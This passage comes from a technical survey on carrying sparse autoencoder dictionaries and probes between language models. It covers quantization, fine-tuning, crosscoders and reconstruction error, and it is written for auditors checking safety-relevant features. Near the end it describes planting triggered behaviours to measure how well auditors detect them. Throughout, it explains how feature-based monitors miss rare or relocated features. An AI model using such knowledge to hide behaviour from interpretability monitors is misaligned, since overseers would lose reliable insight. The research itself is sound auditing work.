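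The same experiments compared dictionaries that differ only in their random seed, for GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and a 33-million-parameter story model. The strongest latents have about half of the squared activation and account for 16–29% of the total discrepancy between dictionaries, while the weakest have about a tenth and account for 28–40%. FVU gives these weak latents very little weight, so a dictionary could lose many of them with little change in its reconstruction score.

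Testing with labelled concepts does not require a counterpart. The test measures, in each model, how well a latent separates texts with a concept, such as French or positive sentiment, from texts without it. It cannot cover most latents in a large dictionary, because no labelled dataset exists for what they represent.

### The same direction on different tokens

Two small constructions are enough to prove that decoder similarity and activation similarity can disagree completely.

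Suppose every activation at some layer points along a single direction g, with a strength s that is sometimes below 2 and sometimes above. A dictionary can reconstruct these activations exactly with two latents that both have g as their decoder direction, one firing when s is at most 2 and the other when s is above 2. Their decoder similarity is 1, but their activation similarity is 0 because they never fire on the same token.

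If the activation is always s(g₁ + g₂), where g₁ and g₂ are perpendicular, two latents can both fire with strength s on every token, one writing g₁ and the other g₂. The reconstruction is again exact, but the decoder similarity is 0 and the activation similarity is 1. Either construction also works as a comparison between two identical dictionaries, if the first latent of one is compared with the second latent of the other.

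Causal similarity is tied to both. When the removal of a latent is a small change, Δⱼ is roughly −zⱼJdⱼ, with J the Jacobian of the rest of the model. If J is the same for every token, the product Δⱼ · Δₖ is zⱼzₖ times a constant, (Jdⱼ) · (Jdₖ), which comes out of the average. Dividing by the sizes of the two effects leaves

causal similarity ≈ activation similarity × cos(Jdⱼ, Jdₖ)

The last factor is the cosine between the two latents' decoder vectors after the later layers have stretched some directions and discarded others. It is at most 1, so under these assumptions causal similarity can't exceed activation similarity. Two latents that fire on different tokens therefore can't have similar effects, and there is no need to run interventions to check. Latents that fire together may have similar, unrelated or opposite effects.

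Two latents can have opposite effects even when their decoder directions are almost identical. For example, the directions (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98. If the later layers use only the second coordinate, removing one latent pushes the logits in exactly the opposite direction from removing the other. Conversely, perpendicular directions can have identical effects if J maps both to the same vector.

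Both assumptions hold only roughly for a transformer. J changes from token to token, so the formula no longer factors neatly. The paper proves a weaker bound that gives more weight to tokens where the latents affect the output more. Removing a strongly active latent can also be a large change. If the output were G(x) = x + 5x³ and x were 0, removing a contribution of 1 would change the output by −6, while the first-order formula predicts −1. The factorization is therefore a good guide to which measurements are worth making, but computing the exact causal similarity requires removing the latents. Between two models, the cosine would also have to compare the source's J with the target's.

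### Matched latents that never fire

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested how far decoder similarity can mislead, using a synthetic network whose features Bal had chosen, so every latent could be checked against the true features. The test did not involve transfer between models. The network compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of them well. Bal trained dictionaries of 128 latents on it, including a good one with 4 active latents per input and a poor one with 13.

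Bal counted a feature as recovered if some latent's decoder direction had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it. Bal then presented inputs that contained only that feature and recorded how often the matched latent fired. The good dictionary recovered all 22 features, but two of the matched latents never fired, despite cosines of 0.9997 and 0.9998. The poor dictionary recovered 18 features, and three of the matched latents never fired.

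The paper's abstract gives a much larger figure of up to 77% for the poor dictionary. That figure comes from an earlier run and counts 17 of 22 best matches, most of which fell below the 0.90 threshold. Among matches that a researcher would have accepted, the failure rates are 2 in 22 and 3 in 18.

The cause in all five cases is a pair of features that the network stores in opposite directions. Features 1 and 8, for example, have a cosine of −0.9998. Latent 78 matches both if one ignores the sign, but it fires on every input with feature 1 and on none with feature 8, because the encoder passes only positive values. Keeping the sign of the cosine would remove these false matches without any drawback. The census also tracks only the best match for each feature, so another latent could fire for feature 8.

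Another failure, which appeared only when Bal ran the same code on Windows, is harder to dismiss. One latent had a cosine of 0.924, so it pointed roughly the right way, but it never fired because its activation was always slightly too low to be among the 13 active latents. A signed cosine check would still have passed it.

A latent that never fires for a feature can still change that feature's output. When Bal forced latent 78 to a negative value, which the encoder can never produce, feature 8's output rose about 310 times as much as the other features' outputs moved on average. So a latent can be useless for monitoring a feature but effective for steering it, and the two uses need separate tests.

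A check on a published GPT-2 dictionary suggests that the problem also occurs outside synthetic networks, though the numbers are tiny. Bal wrote prompts for 83 concepts and compared each concept's difference of means with the decoder directions. With the threshold lowered to 0.5, seven concepts had a match, and one of the seven matched latents never fired on its concept. A single latent was the nearest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Every concept has a nearest latent, even if the dictionary has no latent for that concept.

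After a transfer, there are more ways for a latent to have the right decoder direction but fail to fire. The encoder row and the decoder column are transferred through different maps, each with its own errors. If the target model's activations are larger or smaller than the mapped activations the dictionary expects, a fixed firing threshold can also turn many latents on or off at once. Bal proposes running the encoder once over texts that contain the concept and counting how often the latent fires, which takes little compute.

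### Activation agreement after small changes to the weights

Quantization, which rounds a model's weights to fewer bits, is among the mildest changes a developer makes, and it leaves the coordinates of the residual stream in place. It therefore gives a useful lower limit on how much latents drift. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) kept one dictionary fixed, ran the original and quantized models on identical tokens, and computed the Pearson correlation between each latent's activations in the two models. Duan classed a latent as surviving if the correlation was above 0.9, degraded if it was between 0.5 and 0.9, and damaged if it was below 0.5. The analysis included only latents that fire on more than one token in a thousand.

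| Bits per weight | Pythia-70M: change in perplexity | Pythia-70M: latents surviving | Gemma-2-2B: change in perplexity | Gemma-2-2B: latents surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +1.0% | 98.3% | +2.6% | 99.1% |
| 7 | +2.3% | 86.3% | −5.6% | 81.3% |
| 6 | +14.7% | 62.4% | +4.0% | 51.3% |
| 5 | +71.2% | 38.0% | +17.7% | 27.7% |
| 4 | +371% | 14.5% | +46.1% | 12.4% |

At seven bits, Gemma predicts text slightly better than before, but 18.7% of its latents fall below the threshold. At six bits, perplexity is 4% higher and nearly half the latents have degraded, though none is damaged. Most of the change is a loss of precision in when and how strongly latents fire.

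Gemma's perplexity figures are somewhat suspect. The unrounded model has a perplexity of 458.5 in Duan's main set-up, a loss of 6.1 nats, while Chen and colleagues measured a loss of 2.52 for Gemma-2-2B on their text. Duan's main set-up cuts the text into blocks of 256 tokens, which raises perplexity, and a second measurement with longer context gives 46.4, or 3.8 nats. Perplexity improves at seven bits in both measurements, and at six bits in the second. But a model that performs this badly before rounding is weak evidence that rounding left its behaviour intact. The Pythia results are less dramatic and more believable. At seven bits, perplexity rises by 2.3% while 13.7% of the latents degrade.

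The survival percentages depend heavily on the correlation cutoff. For Pythia at six bits, 80.1% of latents survive with a cutoff of 0.8, 62.4% with 0.9 and 44.4% with 0.95. A latent with a correlation of 0.85 may well keep a usable label, but Duan ran no interventions to test this. Correlation also doesn't change with scale. If rounding halved a latent's activation on every token, the correlation would still be 1, but a monitor with a fixed alarm threshold would miss cases that it used to catch.

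The losses are predictable, which seems to be the most useful finding for transfer. From four statistics of each latent in the original model, a simple classifier predicts survival at six bits with an AUROC of 0.92 for Pythia and 0.97 for Gemma. The best single predictor is the latent's peak activation. In Gemma, 5% of latents in the lowest quarter by peak activation survive, compared with 92% in the highest. Duan also pruned each model until its perplexity roughly matched that of the six-bit version, and this damaged largely the same latents (the rank correlation of the damage was 0.98 in both models). Weakly firing latents appear to be fragile in general, so before transferring the dictionary, an auditor can list the latents most likely to fail.

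### Semantic and structural latents across models of different size

The attribution correlation of Chen and colleagues is the most informative published measure of whether a latent keeps its meaning between models with different weights and widths. It correlates the latent's direct contribution to the logit of the actual next token in one model with its contribution in the other. Unlike causal similarity, it needs no interventions, but it covers only that one logit.

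Chen and colleagues separated structural latents, which respond to a text's form, from semantic latents, which respond to its subject. Structural latents transferred consistently. Semantic latents split into two groups, one that transferred well and one that hardly transferred at all.

An average over semantic latents therefore describes almost none of them. This matters when transferring a dictionary for auditing, because the latents of interest, such as those for deception or harmful requests, are nearly all semantic. A good average score gives little assurance about any one of them, so each would need its own test.

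A low attribution correlation can mean that the carried latent fires on different tokens, or that it fires on the same tokens but pushes towards different words. Reporting activation agreement alongside the correlation separates these cases. If a latent works mainly through later layers, its direct effect on the next token is close to zero in both models, so the correlation gives little evidence of whether its role has changed.

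### Further training restores reconstruction but not always the latents

So far the dictionary has stayed fixed. When a transferred dictionary reconstructs badly, the usual fix is to train it further on the target model. This generally improves reconstruction, but the latents may not keep their original meanings. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, using models that drift step by step. In self-consuming training, each generation of a model trains on text that the previous generation wrote.

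They ran five generations of Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. In each generation, they sampled about 5.1 million tokens from the current model and trained it on them for one pass, with no real text mixed in. Because any further training would change a model, they also ran a control lineage from the same starting point, with the same settings and number of tokens, on fresh real text. They measured damage as the gap between the two lineages at the same generation. This isolates the effect of synthetic text, but a dictionary that lost just as much under ordinary further training would show no damage. By the fifth generation, the Pythia model trained on synthetic text had 2.13 times the perplexity of its control on real text, and the Gemma model had 1.46 times.

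The dictionaries came from the original models. Gupte and colleagues applied them both frozen and after further training on each generation's activations. For Pythia, they used layer 8 of 12 and varied the dictionary's design and size (4,096, 16,384 and 65,536 latents). For Gemma, they used 16,384 latents at layers 5, 12 and 19.

With frozen dictionaries, Pythia's reconstruction and sparsity got worse with each generation for every dictionary size and design, and the damage was greatest for the largest dictionary. In Gemma, the damage depended on depth, with little change at layer 5, a moderate gap at layer 12, and a large one at layer 19. Further training removed most of the reconstruction gap in both models, but some excess active latents remained, mostly in one of the three Pythia designs and at Gemma's layer 19.

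Gupte and colleagues used 35 yes-or-no classification tasks to test whether individual latents still carried concepts. The tasks included identifying a person's profession, the language of a text and the topic of a news story. For each task, they averaged every latent's activation over the text, picked the one, two or five latents that differed most between the classes, and fitted a classifier on those alone. They also fitted a classifier on all the latents.

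In Pythia, classifiers that used only the top few latents got worse with each generation, especially those that used a single latent, and training the dictionary further did not fix them. Classifiers that used all the latents stayed close to the control, so the information was still in the dictionary's output, but no longer in one or two latents that a person could label. Gemma's results were mixed. The clearest loss was at the middle layer with the frozen dictionary, and further training reversed much of it.

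Two tests that remove latents also gave mixed results. The first trains a profession classifier on data where all professors are male and all nurses are female, deletes the latents most tied to gender, and measures how much of the accuracy lost on balanced data is recovered. Pythia showed damage at most settings, and further training did not consistently remove it. Gemma showed damage in the later generations. The second test deletes the latents for one class and checks whether only that class's classifier gets worse. Its scores stayed near zero or changed sign.

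The evidence for a lasting loss of concentrated concepts comes from one small model at one layer, with a single training run per lineage. Gemma's smaller changes are also hard to interpret, because its training used a low-precision format that can round tiny weight updates to zero. No later generation has a native dictionary, so we can't tell whether a new dictionary trained on the fifth-generation Pythia would concentrate the concepts again or whether the model itself had come to spread them out.

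### The rotation argument

That reconstruction can recover without the latents is easy to derive for a simplified dictionary. Let W be a matrix whose k columns are perpendicular directions of unit length, and let the latents simply be the coordinates along them:

z = Wᵀx  and  x̂ = WWᵀx

Now rotate the directions among themselves by any orthogonal matrix Q, so that the new decoder is W′ = WQ. The reconstruction uses

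W′W′ᵀ = WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ

and so it is the same for every input. FVU is unchanged, and so is every score that comes from splicing x̂ into the model. The latents have become z′ = Qᵀz. A classifier on all of them loses nothing, because any score a·z equals (Qᵀa)·z′. A classifier on one latent can lose a great deal.

Take two latents. Let z₁ be +1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent, and let z₂ be +1 or −1 at random. Latent 1 alone identifies the concept every time. After a rotation by 45 degrees the latents are

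z′₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2  and  z′₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

On half of the inputs, z′₁ is zero and carries no information about the concept, so the best classifier that uses only z′₁ is right 75% of the time. The two latents together still determine the concept exactly, since z₁ = (z′₁ − z′₂)/√2. If a rotation spreads a concept evenly over n independent latents of equal variance, each latent's correlation with the concept is only 1/√n, or 0.2 for 25 latents.

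A real SAE differs from this model because its latents can't be negative and its training rewards sparsity, but sparsity doesn't always rule out such rotations. In the two-latent example, the original code has two nonzero latents on every input, while the rotated code has exactly one. Splitting each coordinate into a positive and a negative latent keeps these counts the same and removes the negative values. Sparsity training would therefore favor the rotated version, in which each latent stands for a combination such as "concept present and z₂ positive". *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* proves a related result for a specific feature that never occurs without a general one. A dictionary that merges them into one latent wherever both occur reconstructs the same activation at a lower sparsity penalty, and its latent for the general feature stops firing there.

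The argument shows only that further training can scatter a concept while restoring reconstruction, and in Gemma it mostly did not. The classification tests can miss a concept that moves, because they pick the best latents anew for each model. If a concept moved intact from latent 512 to latent 9,000, the tests would show no damage, although every label attached to latent 512 would now be wrong. Someone who wants to reuse labels has to pick latents in the source model and score the same-numbered latents in the target. If these score much lower than freshly chosen latents, the dictionary still contains the concept but the old label is on the wrong latent.

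## Finding what a transferred dictionary misses in the target model

Comparing latents one by one can show that a label is wrong for the target model, but it can't detect features that have no latent in the dictionary. The target model may have such features because further training created them, or because it is larger and learned something the source model did not. The dictionary describes every activation with a fixed set of latents, so it can't represent these features separately.

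The direction of a missing feature determines what appears in its place. Suppose the dictionary has a latent for the direction (1, 0), and the target has a new feature with direction (0.6, 0.8). On a token where only the new feature is active, at strength 10, the activation is (6, 8). The old latent fires at 6, so an auditor sees a familiar feature at moderate strength, and the remaining (0, 8) goes into the reconstruction error. If the dictionary also had a latent for (0, 1), the two old latents would reconstruct the activation with no error. Studying the error can therefore reveal some missing features but can't show that none are missing.

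### Why averages hide the loss

Take a feature that is active on one token in 10,000 and carries 5% of the squared activation on those tokens. Its share of the total is

0.0001 × 0.05 = 0.000005, or 0.0005%

If tokens have similar norms, losing this feature completely raises FVU from 0.42 to 0.420005. Losing about 2,000 such features would raise it by 0.01.

Downstream loss is more sensitive, but it can still miss a rare feature. If a feature occurs on one token in 10,000 and its absence makes the model's predictions there 2 nats worse, which is a lot, the average loss rises by 0.0002 nats. Papers usually report splice losses to two or three decimals, so this increase would rarely show. A feature for recognising requests for weapons instructions could easily be this rare in ordinary text.

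### Directions that the map cannot carry

A dictionary transferred to a wider model through a linear map can span at most as many dimensions as the source model has, so it misses part of the target model's activation space. A dictionary from Gemma-2-2B (2,304 dimensions) misses at least 1,280 of Gemma-2-9B's 3,584 dimensions. Improving the source dictionary cannot fix this, and Chen and colleagues give it as a partial explanation for the poor reconstruction of their transferred dictionaries.

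A randomly chosen direction would have, on average, 36% of its squared length in the blind region (1,280 / 3,584). For features found only in the larger model, the share is likely to be higher. The downward map R is a regression that predicts the small model's activations from the large model's, and a quantity that the small model doesn't represent doesn't help with that prediction. In the simplest case, where the quantity varies independently of everything else in the target's activation, the output of the best R doesn't depend on it.

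An auditor who already knows a direction g in the target, such as a native probe's difference of means, can run a quick check by comparing g with FRg, the part of g that remains after mapping it to the source model and back. If little remains, the transferred dictionary will miss the concept however many latents it has.

### Structure in the reconstruction error

The error ε = y − ŷ is the natural place to look for missing features. Structure in the error isn't enough to show that a transfer failed, because dictionaries leave highly structured errors even in the models they were trained on. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested published dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, each on the model it was trained on. Linear functions of the original activation explained 15–72% of the variance in the error vector, depending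 on the dictionary, and 70–95% of the variance in its squared length.

They also found that dictionaries of different sizes have high error on the same tokens. Multiplying a small dictionary's squared error on each token by one constant gives a good prediction of a larger dictionary's squared error on that token. This suggests a test for transfer. An auditor can run the transferred dictionary and a native one on the same text, fit the constant that best predicts the transferred dictionary's squared error from the native one's, and sort the tokens by how far the transferred dictionary's error exceeds the prediction. The tokens at the top of the list are hard for the transferred dictionary in particular, and the auditor can read them in context to see what they have in common.

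When the target model has no native dictionary, researchers can compare the transferred dictionary's error on the target model with its error on the source model, as long as both models read the same text. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and applied them to the corresponding chat models. Running the base model on chat data instead of pretraining data raised FVU by about 5%. Switching to the chat model on the same chat data added only another 2–3%. Someone who compared the base model on web text with the chat model on conversations would attribute the whole increase to the chat model, though most of it came from the change in text.

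Reading the worst tokens works best when the missing feature fires on a recognisable kind of text. It is much weaker for rare features. Engels and colleagues used about 247,000 tokens, in which a feature that fires once in 10,000 tokens would appear about 25 times.

### Training a small dictionary on the error

The next step is to look for structure in the reconstruction error ε by collecting it over many tokens, training a new sparse autoencoder to reconstruct it, and interpreting the new latents in the usual way. Latents that fire consistently on some concept are candidates for what the old dictionary lacks.

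Engels and colleagues tried this on a Gemma 2 9B dictionary with about 16,000 latents. They split the error into the part that a linear function of the activation predicts and the rest, then trained a separate dictionary on each part for about 100 million tokens. The dictionary for the linear part had an FVU of about 0.54, compared with 0.59 for the other, and its latents scored about 5 percentage points higher on an automated interpretability test. They take this as evidence that features the original dictionary has not yet learned lie mostly in the linear part. That may be right, but the differences are modest and come from a single starting dictionary. Both error dictionaries also left more than half of their input unexplained, so failing to find a new feature this way is weak evidence that none exists.

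Searching the dictionary's error instead of the full activations also helps only modestly with rare features. It raises a fully missing feature's share of the variance by a factor of 1/FVU, which is only 2.4 when FVU is 0.42. The choice of text matters far more. If the auditor collects text in which the feature is active on one token in ten instead of one in 10,000, its share rises a thousandfold. But to choose that text, the auditor has to guess what is missing. An auditor worried about deception can collect deceptive conversations, but can't collect examples of a behaviour they haven't thought of.

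### Listing the native latents without a counterpart

With a native dictionary, researchers can avoid this guess by matching its latents to those of the transferred dictionary and listing the native latents that have no good match.

The list of native latents with no match in the transferred dictionary will be long, and most of it may be meaningless. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) decided against this kind of matching in *Learning to Read Out* because dictionaries trained with different random seeds learn partly different features even on the same model. Split latents lengthen the list further because each one matches poorly. A second native dictionary, trained with another seed, can provide a baseline. If 30% of the first native dictionary's latents have no match in the second, then finding that 35% have no match in the transferred dictionary indicates very little about what the transfer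 missed. The latents worth examining appear in both native dictionaries but not in the transferred one.

The native dictionary can also be a poor reference. Galichin and colleagues trained their native dictionaries on 0.5 billion tokens and the base dictionaries on 2 billion. The native dictionaries still reconstructed about 9% better, but because they had less training, that lead probably understates how much the transferred dictionaries missed.

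### One dictionary for both models

A crosscoder avoids matching altogether. It is a single sparse dictionary trained on two models at once, with one list of latent activations z and a separate decoder for each model. For a base model and its chat version,

x̂ = Σ zⱼ dⱼ,base + b_base

ŷ = Σ zⱼ dⱼ,chat + b_chat

Both sums run over the same latents with the same activations, and the encoder reads both models' activations on the same token. If latent j matters only to the chat model, its base decoder should shrink towards zero. Researchers therefore look for new features by comparing decoder lengths:

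Δ = ½ [1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖)]

A Δ value near 0.5 suggests a shared latent, and a value of 1 means the base decoder is zero. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, call a latent chat-only if Δ is at least 0.9, which allows the base decoder to be up to a fifth as long as the chat decoder. They tested whether such latents are new on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, using a crosscoder with 73,728 latents, about 100 of which were active per token.

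Their doubts concern the original way of training crosscoders, which adds an L1 penalty to the loss. For each token the penalty is proportional to

Σ zⱼ (‖dⱼ,base‖ + ‖dⱼ,chat‖)

The penalty on decoder length can remove a decoder that is needed to reconstruct the base model's activations. Suppose a concept has strength 2 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, and its latent always fires at 1. With squared error and a penalty weight of 1, the best decoder length ℓ for a concept of strength s minimizes (s − ℓ)² + ℓ, which gives s − 0.5, or zero if that is negative. The chat decoder gets a length of 1.5 and the base decoder gets zero, so the concept looks new even though the base model has it at a fifth of the strength. Minder and colleagues call this Complete Shrinkage.

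The same penalty also permits what they call Latent Decoupling. Suppose both models represent a concept identically, with decoders of length 1. One shared latent firing at 1 has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. Two latents firing at 1 on the same tokens, one with only a base decoder and the other with only a chat decoder, have a total penalty of (1 + 0) + (0 + 1) = 2. The reconstructions are also identical, so the training loss doesn't favor the shared latent. If training produces the pair, a concept common to both models appears as one feature that the chat model gained and another that it lost.

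#### Latent Scaling

To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues ask how well a supposedly new latent explains the base model's activations. They take the latent's chat decoder d and find the multiple β that fits it best to some target vectors t, which has a closed formula:

β = Σ z (d · t) / (‖d‖² Σ z²)

The sums run over tokens. Setting t to the base model's activations gives β_base, and setting it to the chat model's gives β_chat. The ratio ν = β_base / β_chat is near 0 for a concept found only in the chat model and near 1 for one equally present in both. If a latent fires on 100 tokens, and the chat model has the concept on all of them while the base model has it at the same strength on only 70, ν is 0.7. The latent then mostly represents a shared concept, even if its decoder lengths suggest otherwise.

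The calculation can also separate the two causes by using a different t for each. For Complete Shrinkage, t is the part of the activation that the other latents leave unexplained, because a concept ends up there when its decoder disappears. For Latent Decoupling, t is the crosscoder's reconstruction, because other latents rebuild the concept there. Minder and colleagues count a latent as genuinely chat-specific if the ratio is below 0.2 for the unexplained part and below 0.5 for the reconstruction.

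#### What changed with BatchTopK

They compared the L1 crosscoder with one trained by BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest latent activations across a batch of tokens, an average of k per token, and has no penalty on decoder length. A shared concept uses one of these activations if a single latent represents it and two if a pair does, so training favours the shared latent.

| Original model → further training | L1: latents that look new | L1: false | BatchTopK: latents that look new | BatchTopK: false |
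|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B → chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67.1%) | 134 | 1 (0.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B → chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (49.5%) | 97 | 13 (13.4%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B → chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58.1%) | 17 | 2 (11.8%) |
| Gemma 2 2B chat → medical text | 246 | 235 (95.5%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model → more reasoning training | 59 | 58 (98.3%) | 0 | 0 |

A latent counts as false here if its scaling ratio exceeds 0.6. BatchTopK also found more genuine latents. In Gemma's base and chat pair, 301 of its latents had both ratios below 0.2, compared with 13 for L1. Only 134 latents passed the decoder-length test, so that test missed at least 167 of those 301. Latent Scaling is therefore worth running even on a BatchTopK crosscoder.

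Many of the new latents are easy to interpret. One fires when the user has stated something false, and others respond to requests for harmful instructions or to stereotypes. About 40% of the chat-only latents fire mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's, so a comparison on ordinary web text would probably miss them.

To test whether the latents affect behaviour, Minder and colleagues took the base model's activation, added the contributions of chosen latents, and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. On 512 conversations, they measured how much this reduced the KL divergence from the real chat model's predictions. Over the first nine tokens they scored in each response, adding the half of the top-ranked BatchTopK latents with the highest Δ reduced the divergence by 50%, while adding the other half reduced it by 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, ranking by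 Δ did not pick out the latents that mattered, but ranking by Latent Scaling did.

Substituting the whole chat reconstruction closed 78% of the gap on those early tokens and 59% over full responses. Over full responses, substituting the chat model's reconstruction error instead closed slightly more. The BatchTopK crosscoder explains about 87% of the variance in the chat model's activations, but the remaining 13% contains at least as much of the difference in long-run behaviour as all the latents together. So even the better crosscoder lists only part of what chat training changed.

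BatchTopK found no new latents in the medical and reasoning rows of the table. This might mean that the training added no features, or that the crosscoder had no room for them. Minder and colleagues note that the method favours shared latents. A shared latent that lowers the loss by 0.6 in each model lowers the total by 1.2, so it beats a new latent that lowers the loss by 1.0 in one model. When they let each model choose its active latents separately, more latents looked new, but the extra ones were affected by Latent Decoupling.

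Two later designs address this weakness. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) adapts the method to models fine-tuned on narrow data. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) divides the dictionary in advance into latents for model A, latents for model B and shared latents, and reports that this isolates exclusive features better than a standard crosscoder. Comparing a Qwen model with a Llama model, it found a Qwen latent for alignment with Chinese Communist Party narratives and a Llama latent for American exceptionalism. But reserving latents for one model guarantees that some will look exclusive, so Latent Scaling or an intervention has to confirm each of them.

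### New features and old features in new places

Neither Latent Scaling nor decoder length can distinguish a new direction in the chat model from an old one that it now uses on different text. The calculation covers only the tokens where the latent fires. If the base model uses the same direction only on other tokens, β_base is still near zero, and the latent counts as chat-specific.

Minder and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and the case occurs in their L1 crosscoder. It contains 109 pairs of latents in which one looks new, the other looks lost, and their decoders have a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents fire mainly on different text, so both models seem to have the direction but use it for different things.

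If a direction already existed in the source model, the transferred dictionary probably has a latent for it, and the auditor will see that latent fire in unexpected places. If the direction is new, the auditor may see nothing. Galichin and colleagues argue that chat training mostly moves old features. They looked at tokens on which the base and chat activations have a cosine similarity below 0.9, about 13–17% of the total. On these tokens, only 10–50% of the latents active in at least one model were active in both. Even so, the base dictionary's reconstruction of the chat activation had only 0.3–0.7 times the error of using the base activation as an approximation.

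Their main case is refusal in Gemma 2 2B. They computed the chat model's refusal direction as the mean activation on harmful requests minus the mean on harmless ones. They then tried to rebuild it from the decoder directions of the 64 base-dictionary latents whose activation in the chat model rose most on harmful requests. The best non-negative combination had a cosine of 0.51 with the refusal direction and left 74% of that direction's squared length unexplained. Removing this partial direction from the chat model disabled refusal about as well as removing the full one. With 64 latents chosen from the base model's activations, the cosine was 0.34 and removal worked much less well. The two sets share only 5 latents.

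This is good evidence that old features take part in refusal, but much weaker evidence that fine-tuning added nothing. The unexplained 74% might be a new feature, or it might result from the 64-latent limit. A dictionary with 65,536 latents in 2,304 dimensions can rebuild almost any direction given enough of them, so the useful comparison is with a native dictionary using the same number of latents.

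### Dictionaries and training checkpoints

Features can also disappear during training, so a dictionary fitted to the final model may lack latents for features present at an earlier checkpoint. A study by He and colleagues tracked features in the readout, the matrix that turns the last residual stream vector into a score for each token. They fitted one dictionary to the readout at 32 checkpoints in each of four models, giving every feature a separate decoder direction at each checkpoint. Some features faded early, some persisted and others emerged late, with the greatest reorganization in the Pythia models between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training. Because these are features of the weights, the study doesn't measure how badly an activation dictionary fitted to the final model would do on an early checkpoint, but it makes failure there plausible.

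It also shows the opposite danger, that a tool from a later checkpoint can make an early model look more capable than it behaves. After "The keys to the cabinet", Pythia-1B at step 1,000 prefers "is" to "are". Feeding the same internal state to the final model's readout switches the preference to the correct "are". The early model already encodes the information, but its own readout does not yet express it.

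### Probes on the error, and planted behaviours

For a concept with labelled examples, an auditor can train three probes on the target model: one on the activation y, one on the reconstruction ŷ and one on the error ε. If the concept is readable from y and ε but not from ŷ, the dictionary has lost it. Success on ε alone does not prove this, because a probe on the error can also read concepts that the latents represent well. Engels and colleagues found that part of the error is a linear function of the activation, and if ε ≈ By, a probe w on the error is approximately the probe Bᵀw on the activation. The drop in accuracy from y to ŷ therefore measures the loss, and the probe on ε helps locate what was lost. Probing ŷ instead of the latents also avoids giving the classifier tens of thousands of inputs to overfit.

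None of these methods has a known detection rate on a real model, since nobody knows all of the model's features. An auditor can estimate the rate by planting a behaviour. The auditor fine-tunes one copy of the target to respond in a particular way to a rare trigger, and a second copy on the same text without the trigger. Any change common to both copies then comes from the fine-tuning in general. The auditor runs the frozen dictionary on both copies and shows the latents and tokens that differ most to a colleague who doesn't know the trigger. Repeating this with rarer triggers and weaker responses shows how rare the trigger or how weak the response can be before the colleague misses the behaviour.

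If the colleague finds the trigger through an old latent that now fires on it, the dictionary can expose an old feature in a new place. If the colleague finds it only through the reconstruction error, the dictionary lacked the feature. Planted behaviours may be easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training, because a short run on narrow text could leave an unusually strong trace. The measured rate is therefore best read as an upper estimate, and a dictionary that misses the planted trigger should not be trusted to reveal an unknown one.

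## Probe accuracy in the new model, and whether the model uses the probed direction

A transferred probe is easier to test than a transferred dictionary because it only has to detect one concept, whereas a dictionary has to account for everything in an activation. The result depends on how much of the old probe the researcher keeps. Even excellent accuracy does not show whether the target model uses the probed direction.

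### Old probe, new threshold, new weights

The strictest test uses the map to carry the probe's direction into the target model and keeps the original threshold for classifying the concept as present. A looser test keeps the mapped direction but sets a new threshold based on the probe's scores on the target model. The loosest test keeps only the features, such as latents of a transferred dictionary, and fits new classifier weights to labelled activations from the target model.

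AUROC doesn't show whether the source model's threshold still works in the target. Suppose the source model's scores are normally distributed within each class with a standard deviation of 1, and their mean is 0 for texts without the concept and 2 for texts with it. A threshold of 1.28 flags 10% of the negative texts and 76% of the positive ones. If the map lowers every score by 1 in the target, AUROC stays at 0.92, but the old threshold flags 1% of the negatives and only 39% of the positives. Lowering the threshold to 0.28 restores the original rates.

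Resetting a probe's threshold to a chosen false-positive rate takes little labelling, because that rate depends only on texts without the concept. If the concept is rare, ordinary text from the target model works nearly as well as labelled negatives. Retraining on transferred features requires labelled texts both with and without the concept. If retraining succeeds, it shows that the features still carry the concept, but it doesn't show that the old decision rule works.

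Chen and colleagues tested a dictionary carried from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M. For each of eight classification datasets, they picked the k latents whose average activation in the source model differed most between the two classes, with k from 1 to 50, and trained a classifier on those latents in the source. In the strictest test, they applied this classifier unchanged to the same-numbered latents in the target. It did clearly better than a classifier on random latents on most datasets, but it did badly at recognising programming languages and natural languages. In the loosest test, they retrained the classifier on the same latents in the target. It then nearly matched one trained on a native dictionary at every k, including on the datasets where the unchanged classifier had failed. Dictionaries for GPT-2 gave a similar pattern.

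A classifier on one latent (k = 1) has only a weight and a threshold. Unless the weight changes sign, retraining can't change how the classifier ranks the texts, so any gain in accuracy comes from moving the threshold. Much of the apparent transfer failure at small k is therefore probably miscalibration, which a new threshold would fix. With more latents, retraining can also change their relative weights, so we can't tell from the comparison whether a gain comes from the weights or the threshold.

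They also trained a probe on the smaller model's whole activation, then mapped the larger model's activations down to the smaller model's space and applied the probe to them without retraining. It was about as accurate as a probe trained directly on the larger model.

### Retention above chance and its ceiling

For probes, the retention ratio is the transferred probe's AUROC minus ½, divided by the native probe's AUROC minus ½. If the native AUROC is 0.95 and the transferred AUROC is 0.90, the ratio is 0.40/0.45, or 89%. This makes the loss look small, but the transferred probe ranks a random negative text above a random positive one 10% of the time, compared with 5% for the native probe. AUROC can't exceed 1, so near the top it changes little even when the separation between the classes changes a lot.

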